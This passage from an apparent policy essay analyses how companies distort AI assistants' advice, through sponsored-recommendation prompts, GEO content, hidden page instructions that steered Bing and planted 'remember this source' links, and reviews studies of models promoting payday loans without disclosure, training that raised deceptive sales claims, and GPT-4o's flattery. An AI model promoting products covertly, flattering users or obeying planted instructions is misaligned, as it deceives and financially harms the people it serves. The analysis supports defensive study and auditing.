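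The researchers wrote the instructions, so the first objection is right that the experiments provide no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its own users. But they do show that most of these models would do much of what a travel site's operator wanted after a polite hint. And if nobody asked the models to keep quiet about sponsorship, obedience can't explain why they didn't mention it.

When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A travel site that wanted an impartial assistant would therefore have had to test whether the instruction worked.

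Users had more success in Maier and colleagues' experiments. The researchers added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's two models. Their paper's title credits the table, but the same sentence also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, so the result is unsurprising. In a fairer test, a sentence that told the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, without mentioning price, cut the open models' rate to 4%. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser reduced it only to 20%. All these requests depend on the user already suspecting a bias.

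The worst results involved loans. The researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial trouble. People who need money urgently are unlikely to ask for a comparison of their options first. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 recommended such a loan 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues counted a promotion in all 200 replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and in 96% of replies from the open models. Their count may be too high, because software searched for phrases such as "payday loan" and would include a warning against one. They checked 30 replies by hand and put such errors below 2%, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate several times higher.

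### What may a deployer tell a model to do?

Deployers such as the travel site in these experiments have had a good deal of freedom in how they use AI models. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of chatbots that weave advertising into their replies, noted that neither OpenAI's nor Google's terms then forbade using their models for personalized ads. The researchers built such a chatbot using only prompts. Adding ads lowered its scores on reasoning, mathematics and coding tests by only 2–3%. In an experiment with 179 people, participants had trouble noticing the ads and tended to prefer the replies that contained them.

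Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow a business to have Claude promote the business's products over competitors', but forbid Claude from deceiving users in ways that harm their interests. Most people would accept the first rule, since customers on a furniture shop's website expect to hear about that shop's furniture. The second is harder to apply. If Claude recommends a sponsored flight on a travel site without mentioning the sponsorship, that might count as harmful deception when the flight costs $750 more than an alternative, or as ordinary salesmanship when the prices are equal.

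Agents that make purchases widen the problem, because the user may never see the options that the agent rejected. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, discusses Amazon's shopping agents, one of which can buy products from other websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its advertising relationships affect recommendations. The brief gives no evidence that Amazon steers customers in this way, but argues that it has an incentive to and that customers couldn't find out if it did.

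Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, especially in fields such as finance and health care. This duty would require acting in the user's best interest within the task the user has delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. They consider disclosure alone too weak because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, from the Open Markets Institute, argues for a weaker requirement that agents either work for their users or make clear that they are working for a corporation.

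Senator Mark Warner's draft bill of June 2026 would prohibit agents from benefiting at their users' expense, but its prospects are uncertain. A duty of loyalty would also resolve much of the dispute over authorized changes, because a company's approval would no longer be enough to make a change proper if the company also owed loyalty to the user.

### Training a model to win

Developers can unintentionally make a model less honest, even without a sponsor. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to compete for customers, voters and social media attention.

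1. The model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, based on its Amazon description.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different customers, each of whom explained their thoughts and chose a pitch.
3. The researchers discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to write more like the winner. In a variant of the method, they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts.

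El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check new pitches for claims that the product description did not support. They summarize the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. For Llama, the basic method produced the 6.3-point gain in its share of wins and a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The variant produced a slightly smaller gain and the 14.0% rise.

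The percentages also make a small change look large. Under the variant, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. The other model, Qwen, misrepresented products more often after training but gained almost no sales under the basic method, so misrepresentation and sales did not always rise together.

In the social media test, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Both models got worse on most of the other measures, including populist rhetoric and disinformation in election messages. The experiment gives fair evidence that competition for approval can make a model somewhat less truthful, but little evidence that the decline is steep or inevitable. The training was brief and the models were small, so longer training could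 have a larger effect. A developer could also avoid most of the effect by penalizing false claims.

The best-known case in a deployed product involved flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Tests before the release looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

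Nobody tampered with GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not intend to make it flatter users. The company has a commercial interest in pleasing users, but its account doesn't show that revenue drove the decision. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in a position paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, see a more general problem with training models to win approval for their next reply. When people ask about relationships or long-term plans, what they want to hear often differs from what helps them. Anderson and colleagues report that flattering models make people more dependent and less inclined to act generously towards others. They propose that developers offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being.

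OpenAI corrected GPT-4o quickly because the flattery was blatant and users complained in public. Users would have had much less to complain about if a model had learned from the same kind of ratings to recommend slightly more expensive chairs.

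## Do many small distortions outweigh a rare attack?

A slightly overpriced chair costs one buyer a few dollars, whereas a coding agent that secretly weakened a country's software could cost its economy a trillion dollars. Comparing the two problems requires estimating how often each occurs as well as how bad it is. The estimates are very rough, but they show which assumptions the case against ordinary companies depends on.

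### A rough comparison

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists several meanings of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its cost. In the paper's example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

By the same method, a rare attack with a yearly probability $p$ and a cost $L$ has an expected cost of $p \times L$ a year. The yearly harm from many small distortions is

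$$D = Q \times s \times d \times l,$$

where $Q$ is the number of answers that bear on a purchase or a similar choice, $s$ is the share that promotion distorts, $d$ is the share of distorted answers that change what someone chooses, and $l$ is the average loss from a changed choice.

There are no good measurements of these quantities, so the values below are assumptions. Suppose that AI assistants give 10 billion such answers a year and that promotion distorts 1% of them, or 100 million. If one in ten of those distorted answers leads to a worse choice, and each worse choice costs $20, the total loss is $200 million a year. An attack that cost $1 trillion would have the same expected annual cost if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

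Ten billion answers a year is a plausible figure. Spread over ChatGPT's weekly users alone, it comes to about eight each. Wen and colleagues cite a survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI to find products or for related tasks. The 1% and the one in ten are closer to guesses. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Yearly harm from distortions | Equivalent yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack |
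|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 billion answers | $2 billion | 1 in 500 |
| 0.1% distorted | $20 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5% distorted | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% of distorted answers change a choice | $20 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% of distorted answers change a choice | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $2 lost per changed choice | $20 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| $200 lost per changed choice | $2 billion | 1 in 500 |
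| All three low values, with 10 billion answers | $200,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| All four high values | $500 billion | 1 in 2 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 2.5 million, although no assumption changed by more than a factor of 100. Anyone who starts with a firm opinion could therefore find numbers to support it.

The table also shows what must be true for the argument against companies to hold. Someone who puts the chance of a trillion-dollar attack at 1 in 100 a year expects it to cost $10 billion a year, fifty times the first estimate for distortions. To match that, promotion would have to distort 5% of answers, with an average loss of $200. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 can accept that distortions outweigh the attack using the original numbers.

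The average loss depends heavily on the worst cases. If 99 in 100 changed choices cost $20 and one costs $5,000, the average is about $70 and the yearly total is about $700 million. Large losses are plausible in medicine and finance. One link that Microsoft found contained an instruction for assistants to remember a financial blog as the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency. Microsoft also gives a hypothetical example of a small business that fails after putting its reserves into cryptocurrency on a manipulated assistant's advice.

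When a customer pays $20 too much for a chair, the chair maker gains that $20. Society as a whole loses only if the customer ends up with a less suitable chair or the company wastes money on promotion. By contrast, an attack that forces banks to rewrite their software destroys value outright. The $200 million is therefore an estimate of harm to users, and the loss to society could be much smaller.

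### How bad could the rare attack be?

The trillion-dollar figure is also an assumption. If the attack cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, a yearly chance of 1 in 500,000 would be enough to match the $200 million. Researchers who study secret loyalties also worry about a permanent seizure of power, which would be even worse and is hard to put a price on.

This is the strongest reason to put rare attacks first, but if $L$ has no upper limit, even a minuscule $p$ outweighs every ordinary harm, whatever the evidence about companies. The same reasoning would favour any imaginable catastrophe. It is more useful to ask how an attack would reach so many victims. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding-agent attack that does so because a handful of agents write most American code. The value of $p$ would rise if, as they suggest in a footnote could happen, AI hacking tools gave many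 moderately skilled attackers abilities that once took a state's resources.

Experience is a poor guide to $p$. If $p$ is 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of an attack within a decade is about 1 in 500. Over those ten years, people would almost certainly see small losses totaling $2 billion and no attack, just as they would if an attack were impossible.

### Do small errors stay small?

Many distorted answers may have the same cause. Wen and colleagues warn that a small change in the pages an assistant retrieves can redirect its answers at scale, and that users have little chance to contest the result. Although the expected total in the formula stays the same, since a thousand bad purchases cost the same whether one web page or a thousand led to them, a shared cause makes an unusually bad year more likely. If 100,000 people put their savings into the same obscure cryptocurrency, their purchases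 push up the price, and many of them lose money when it falls. A shared error is also harder to catch by asking a second assistant.

On the other hand, different assistants often use different sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* summarizes an audit in which only 26% of the domains cited by Bing and Perplexity overlapped. A larger audit of 11,500 queries found less than 20% overlap between Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini. A page that misleads one assistant may therefore never reach another, although companies can pay to publish on many sites.

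Distortions could also reinforce themselves if an assistant repeats a planted claim, someone publishes the answer, and another assistant finds it and takes it for independent support. The same survey describes an audit in which a detector classified about 16% of 19,154 retrieved pages as AI-generated. That makes the loop possible, but the figure doesn't show how many of the pages contained promotion, and AI detectors make mistakes.

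The formula also leaves out the loss of trust. Suppose a useful answer is worth $5 to the person who gets it, and bad experiences lead people to forgo 1% of the 10 billion answers. They would lose $500 million in benefits, more than the direct loss from the bad purchases. However, some distrust would be healthy if it mainly led people to stop relying on assistants for questions where companies had manipulated the answers.

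Finally, people with worse aims can use the techniques that companies pay for. Software that writes ten articles about an invented wristband could do the same for an invented cancer cure. Nestaas and colleagues tested the method that promoted their cameras on a fictional newspaper, as a propagandist might. They placed instructions on an unrelated page telling Bing to cite only that newspaper. The attack worked up to 25% of the time, and in 80% of the successful cases Bing did not mention the page that contained the instructions. But none of these techniques gives anyone access to a model's weights, so widespread paid promotion would do little to bring about the most severe attacks.

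### Accumulation and gradual disempowerment

Two well-known works argue that AI could cause a catastrophe through many small changes. Both could be used to support the argument about companies, but neither makes that argument.

Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, misinformation has polluted public debate, household devices are insecure, governments watch everyone, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and a society that might once have coped falls apart.

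Companies appear in Kasirzadeh's story as a few technology conglomerates that control AI and as opponents of the taxes needed to pay for a basic income. She discusses AI assistants that manipulate people through recommendations, but not chair makers or GEO firms. The catastrophe also still needs a trigger, which in her illustration is an attack. This suggests that small distortions and rare attacks may make each other more dangerous. If years of bad advice left people less able to agree on what was happening in a crisis, and so raised the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000, the expected cost would rise by $50 million a year, a quarter of the direct harm in the first estimate. No evidence yet connects shopping advice to such an effect.

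In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose power without an attack or even a triggering event. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure on these systems to serve people weakens. Companies play a larger part in this account than in Kasirzadeh's. Those that keep close human oversight lose to competitors that hand decisions to AI, and the winners use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

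This account comes closest to commercial manipulation when it discusses consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to leave some purchases to AI recommendations. If those recommendations depend on which company has the best GEO firm, then spending on chairs reflects less accurately which chairs people like, and manufacturers have less reason to make good ones. This extends their argument, which is about AI replacing human decisions, not about companies corrupting the AI's advice. Adding up $20 losses would leave out this effect, because it harms even customers who were happy with their purchase.

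Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both works count only feedback that makes the danger worse, although people also resist. They form movements, pass laws and reject technologies, and any of these can change the course of events. The objection is a little too sweeping, since Kasirzadeh's illustration allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organize in time. But neither work examines resistance in much detail, and commercial manipulation has already provoked resistance from Reddit's moderators, China's internet regulator and Microsoft.

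Developers could also change writers' incentives. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulated a platform that rewards writers for facts their sources support and penalizes suspected manipulation. Writers added more substance, the answers improved, and writers' overall exposure stayed about the same in all nine settings. Real GEO firms would try to make their claims look well sourced, so the gains might be smaller in practice.

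### Do rival promotions cancel out?

Promotion by one company may undo promotion by another. Suppose that an assistant compares two chairs by their true quality, $q_1$ and $q_2$, plus whatever promotion adds, $e_1$ and $e_2$. The order depends on

$$(q_1 - q_2) + (e_1 - e_2).$$

If both makers promote their chairs equally well, the second term is zero and the better chair wins. On this view, a huge amount of promotion could do little damage if companies share it evenly.

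Some experimental evidence supports this. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of rewriting pages to make AI models cite them earlier, such as adding statistics or using a more authoritative tone. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. When the researchers increased the share of sellers using the two best methods, those sellers' average gain fell steadily towards zero. However, they tested only legitimate rewriting, and false claims about a product have had much larger effects in other experiments.

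Equal promotion is also unlikely. Puerto and colleagues found that moving a product's page to the top of what the model read raised the product by an average of 2.77 places in retail, far more than any rewriting did. Companies that can afford conventional search engine optimization would keep that advantage. In the simulations of *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), once 80% of competitors were optimizing, pages that used a single standard strategy were less visible than pages had been when nobody optimized. A method that took competitors' pages into account still performed better than the alternatives. A company with better software could therefore stay ahead in a crowded market even if its chair were not the best.

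Competing manipulations can do harm even when they cancel each other out. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete for recommendations. As more of the products used hidden instructions, all four were recommended less, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. The outcome was better when the model chose a news source. When several sources manipulated it, Claude went back to a neutral service that collected news from many outlets, or chose none.

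Rivals also share interests. Two supplement makers disagree about whose capsules are best, but both want people to believe that the capsules work. Their promotion might cancel out in a ranking of brands but still persuade someone to buy a useless product. The argument that rival promotion cancels out is therefore least reassuring in health and investment, where buying anything at all may be the most expensive mistake.

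### How much does hidden persuasion change?

The share of distorted answers that change a choice is probably the hardest number in the formula to estimate. The nearest thing to a field test concerns politics. For Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

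- One group kept using the ordinary chatbot.
- Another group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The first estimate's margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did show a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

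The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade, and raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Those who received the arguments shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after an open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

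Shopping differs in ways that should help a company. Someone who asks for the best office chair has already raised the subject, often has no firm opinion, and may buy within minutes. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues resembles shopping more closely. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some a favourable view and the rest a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues also say that biased sources, including those that GEO supplies, could have larger effects than their instructions to the chatbot did.

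Someone buying a chair can also check its price and reviews and may be able to return it, whereas an opinion about basic income comes with none of these protections. People may also notice the bias. Participants who received covert persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. That would discourage a developer from manipulating its own assistant, but it would matter much less to an outside company, which would not be the one losing subscribers.

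Some evidence suggests that AI can persuade people to part with money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But the AI openly asked for money, and giving to a charity is different from choosing which of two chairs to buy.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that results like these have not carried over to the real world, where systems this persuasive should have had a visible influence but have not. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than experiments suggest, but it distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Lying about a chair's height on a product page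 is manipulation. The seller does not have to win an argument, because the buyer already wants a chair that fits and only has to believe the number.

Neither 1% nor 21% is therefore a reliable estimate for purchases. With the other original assumptions unchanged, the formula would give yearly losses of $20 million at 1% and $420 million at 21%. An experiment could narrow this range by randomly giving shoppers neutral or manipulated recommendations and recording what they bought, what they paid and whether they returned it.

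### More frequent, more harmful or more neglected?

The claim that companies corrupt AI systems more than attackers do can mean that companies do it more often, that companies cause more total harm, or that the problem of corruption by companies is more neglected. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

There is a good case that small distortions by ordinary companies are more frequent than attacks on the most advanced models. Researchers found hundreds of thousands of promotional articles in a single Chinese network, while one security researcher carried out the best-documented outside attack on a deployed model's training data. It is less clear whether companies distort AI systems more often than ordinary criminals do, because no survey has counted both groups in the same way.

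Many small distortions could do more or less total harm than a rare attack. The answer depends on numbers that are uncertain by factors of ten or more, and on how much weight a person gives to a disaster that may never happen. Frequency alone doesn't determine which is worse, since a million distortions that cost two cents each do less damage than one fraud that costs $50,000.

How neglected a problem is affects how much good more effort would do, so a smaller problem can deserve the next dollar. Suppose that rare attacks have an expected cost of $1 billion a year and commercial distortions cost $200 million. If spending $1 million on checking shopping answers reduced the distortions by 5%, it would save $10 million. If spending the same amount on protecting model weights reduced the chance of an attack by 0.5%, it would save $5 million. The checks would be the better investment even though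 they address a problem one-fifth the size. If the protection instead reduced the chance by 2%, it would save $20 million and be the better investment.

It is not obvious which problem is more neglected. Reports on the security of advanced AI mostly leave out commercial actors, but search companies, regulators and academics who study GEO already work on commercial manipulation. Banerjee and Aarne consider the defences against tampering with advanced models badly underdeveloped too, and doubt that market incentives alone will get better ones funded. A developer may lose customers if its shopping advice becomes noticeably bad, but a backdoor does not hurt its business until somebody uses or discovers it.

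## How should a threat model count many weak adversaries?

Threat models usually start with one attacker and one victim, whom *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls Mallory and Alice. Mallory keeps trying until an attack works, so Alice is safe only if she blocks every possible attack. Herley argues that this model makes no sense for the internet as a whole. Even if two million criminals were attacking its two billion users, there would be a thousand users for each criminal, so most users could not have an attacker to themselves.

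An attacker who wants money also stops when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Herley includes in that cost the work of finding victims and turning access into cash, and he considers it the main limit on attackers. If sending spam were free, spam would crowd out all other internet traffic.

Some attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley told a conference in 2010 that once an attacker has the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. An attack that takes work for each victim is profitable only if the victims are unusually valuable. The paper Herley presented at the conference, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that most users never experience most attacks.

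Any company with something to sell can try to influence an AI assistant, and a billion people may use the same one. Such a company also mostly avoids two problems that hold criminals back. A thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out, usually through an accomplice whose account works only once or twice, whereas a supplement maker whose capsules an assistant recommends is paid through its own checkout. The thief also has to work out which victims are worth the trouble, while the supplement maker's customers identify themselves by asking the assistant a relevant question.

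Defences against the strongest attacker don't stop an AI assistant from reading a supplement maker's web page. Some promotion will always get through, so the developer needs to know what share of the assistant's answers it changes.

Weak defences can be useful against a large number of attackers. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft paper, gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. An attacker who finds out one dog's name may get into an account, but finding out a million would cost far more than the names are worth. Similarly, a filter that any determined seller could get round is worth having if doing so costs more than most sellers expect to earn.

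### What happens when attempts get cheaper?

A hypothetical market has 55,550 supplement sellers who differ in how much they expect to gain from one attempt to influence an assistant. The expected gain is the profit from a success multiplied by the chance of success. Penalties in this market are too rare to matter.

| Number of sellers | Expected gain from an attempt |
|---|---|
| 50 | $20,000 |
| 500 | $2,000 |
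| 5,000 | $200 |
| 50,000 | $20 |

If an attempt costs $250, it is profitable for 550 sellers. If software for writing promotional articles cuts the cost by just 40%, to $150, an attempt becomes profitable for 5,550 sellers, about ten times as many. A further cut to $100 attracts nobody new, while a cut to $10 brings in the other 50,000.

An assessor who modelled only the most capable seller would miss this change, because the 50 biggest sellers were trying all along. The assessor would also miss a cheap remedy. Adding $100 to the cost of an attempt would deter 5,000 of the 5,550 sellers, though not the biggest ones.

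The example overstates the final number of sellers because it keeps their gains fixed. Each seller gains less as more of them join in. Chu and Hou found this when every skincare brand in their tests adopted the same strategy. Some sellers would lose money and stop.

### How do sellers respond to a new rule?

Sellers also change their methods when an assistant changes its rules. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this kind of adaptation as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people. A player called Contestant, who starts with features $x$, can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses

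$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,[f(y) - c(x,y)].$$

Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to get accepted.

In their example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school admits pupils by counting books. Parents respond by buying books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will pay for up to 50 more to get a place. The school can adapt by requiring 150. Families that started with 100 will buy the other 50, but families that started with 99 would need 51, so they won't buy any. The school gets the pupils it wanted, but many of their families have wasted money on books.

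An assistant that favors pages with statistics and a confident tone creates the same problem. If it raises its standard to compensate for optimized pages, an honest supplement maker has to pay for optimization too.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 user comments, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for local recommendations. They assumed that spammers could easily add words but would lose business if they left out a web address or phone number. A classifier built on these assumptions beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only slightly, and it tolerated errors in the assumptions. However, the researchers simulated the adaptation, and real spammers might have found tricks that the simulation left out.

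The result suggests that an assistant should give little weight to features that sellers can add cheaply. An independent laboratory's analysis of a capsule's contents deserves more weight than the number of statistics on the maker's page. Penalties for cheating also matter, but the game has none. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the missing element as audit risk.

### An assistant for supplement questions

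An assistant that searches the web to answer questions such as whether magnesium helps with sleep and which brand to buy would be an attractive target. Wang Dingtao, who described GEO firms' methods to Beijing Youth Daily, said that makers of health products were among the keener buyers of their services, because margins are high and industry standards are immature.

The operator can begin by listing who would gain from a changed answer, how they could change it and what an attempt would cost. Earlier investigators found or paid the package prices below.

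| Who gains | Channel | Price of an attempt | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supplement maker | GEO package of articles and posts | From under $2 to several hundred dollars | Accounts that promote several unrelated brands |
| Established brand | Paid articles on news sites | Depends on the site, so ask a vendor for a quote | Near-identical articles on many sites |
| Website that earns commission on sales | List of the "best" supplements | A few minutes with a language model | Lists whose publisher earns money from the winner |
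| Forum seller | Comments by supposed customers | Close to nothing | Accounts that keep naming one brand |
| Any company with a website | "Summarize with AI" button | Nothing, with a free plugin | Links that tell the assistant to remember a company |
| The assistant's own developer | Training or selecting models to increase ad revenue | No outside payment | The measures used to choose which model to release |

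Only the developer's staff can check the last row. Outsiders could look for most of the others.

The next task is to measure how often these attempts succeed. Testers could write 300 neutral questions that name no brand and put them to the assistant every week from new accounts. They would also have the same model answer each question from the same search results, with pages by anyone with a hidden financial interest removed. A pharmacist would then compare the two answers without knowing which was which. This design separates the effect of promotion from any existing preference the model has for famous brands.

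Testers can use invented products to find out how easily a page gets into an answer. They could buy a GEO package for a supplement brand that doesn't exist, much as Tang and colleagues did for a fictitious company. False health claims would be safer to test on a private copy of the search results, since someone might go looking for the product. To audit the model itself, testers could swap the brand names on two otherwise identical product pages. If the model recommends the famous name even when the other product is better, it has a commercial bias that no outsider needed to plant.

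The operator then has to decide how much distortion to tolerate, and the limit should depend on the question. It might accept distortion in 1% of answers about which brand to buy, where most mistakes cost a few dollars, but in only 0.1% of answers about whether a supplement works. For questions about whether a supplement is dangerous to take with a medicine, even one distorted answer in 100,000 might be too many.

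Testing can't confirm all these targets. If testers check $n$ randomly chosen answers and find no distortion, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. They would need 300 clean answers to confirm the 1% target and 3,000 for the 0.1% target. The target for dangerous combinations would take 300,000, far more than a pharmacist could read. For questions about those combinations, the operator should close the channel and answer only from official drug information. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, similarly told Beijing Youth Daily that assistants should not draw firm medical conclusions from a single source and that people should review high-risk answers.

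Finally, the operator chooses which part of the seller's calculation to change. The operator could recommend a form and dose of magnesium and name brands only when the user asks. This would sharply reduce the gain from promoting a brand, and people who only want to know whether magnesium works would lose little. It would not address the interest that all sellers share in having people believe in magnesium. The operator could also require an independent laboratory test before recommending any brand, which would raise the cost of an attempt. Sellers might respond with fake certificates, so the testers would have to repeat their measurements after each change.

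### What happened with link spam?

For decades, search companies have dealt with sellers who adapt to their ranking methods. Google's early ranking method treated a link to a page as a sign of quality, and companies responded by buying links. Google now classes as spam both paying for a link to improve a ranking and sending someone a free product in return for a review with a link.

Google still accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising if the website adds a tag, such as "sponsored", to the link's code. Readers can click on a tagged link, but it doesn't improve the advertiser's ranking, which removes the reward for manipulation.

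The same tag would be less effective with an AI assistant, which can read "this brand works best" in a paid article and repeat it regardless of how the link is tagged. Publishers would have to label the paid text itself in a form that software can read, and assistants would have to disregard that text when making recommendations.

The contest over search rankings has never ended. Google announced further spam policies in 2024 (Google, *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). Rijo reported that Google had released four spam updates in 2026 by early October and that the cycle had shortened to 37 days (*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, 2026). Montti noted that the August update seemed to target mass-produced AI content (*Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, 2026). Schwartz reported that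 Google extended its guidance on user-generated spam in late October to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (*Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, 2026).

### Can Google enforce its policy on AI answers?

Google uses software and human reviewers to enforce its spam rules, which have explicitly covered AI answers since May 2026. Removal from the search results is a serious threat to a company that manipulates answers through its own website.

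The threat of a Google penalty is much weaker against someone who promotes a supplement on Reddit, because the commenter has no website for Google to penalize. Southern (2026) makes this sort of difficulty his main point in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, citing experiments by Zhang and colleagues with planted forum text. Google could instead penalize whichever brand a comment promotes, but then companies could get their rivals penalized by posting spam that promotes them.

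The penalty a company risks also depends on where users are. Google has a policy against outside companies placing articles on a respected website mainly to benefit from its search ranking. For users outside the European Economic Area, Google may take action against such pages. For users inside it, Google may only rank that part of the website on its own merits. A supplement maker that pays for an article on a news site therefore risks a lighter penalty there.

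The best available evidence of results concerns companies that publish a list of the best products in their field and put themselves first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined Google's AI answers to 100 questions about the best business software on three dates between April and June 2026. The answers cited such lists 323 times. In 224 of them (69%), the answer did not recommend the company that wrote the list. One customer-support company, Pylon, ranked itself first and praised Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout. Google's answer cited Pylon's page and recommended the other three.

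Rijo reports that by October the share of such answers that left out the list's publisher had risen to 83%, and citations of these lists had fallen by 38%. Many sites that relied on the tactic had also lost ordinary search traffic since January. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional 'best of' listicles* reports that several software brands lost 30–50% of their visibility, though these figures also come from Ray's research.

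Ray infers that Google changed how it treats the lists, but she can't see how Google's system works. The companies left out were mostly little known, so the assistant might never have recommended them. Ray also advises companies that Google has penalized, which gives her a commercial interest. Still, if most self-ranking lists now lead to recommendations of the publisher's rivals, publishing them has become a poor investment for small companies, though Ray saw established brands continue to get both the citation and the recommendation.

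### Following the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the point where blocking spam would be hardest for spammers to get round. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam advertising drugs, software, herbal products and fake luxury goods. They then bought more than 100 of the products and traced who registered each website, who hosted it, who shipped the goods and which bank took the payment.

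Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and most of the herbal products and fake luxury goods went through one bank in St. Kitts and Nevis. Banks were much harder for spammers to replace than domains or hosting, because few banks would knowingly handle such payments and opening a new merchant account took days of checks. A single company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer could move to another registrar and buy a new domain for under a dollar. Computers to host the sites were also cheap and plentiful.

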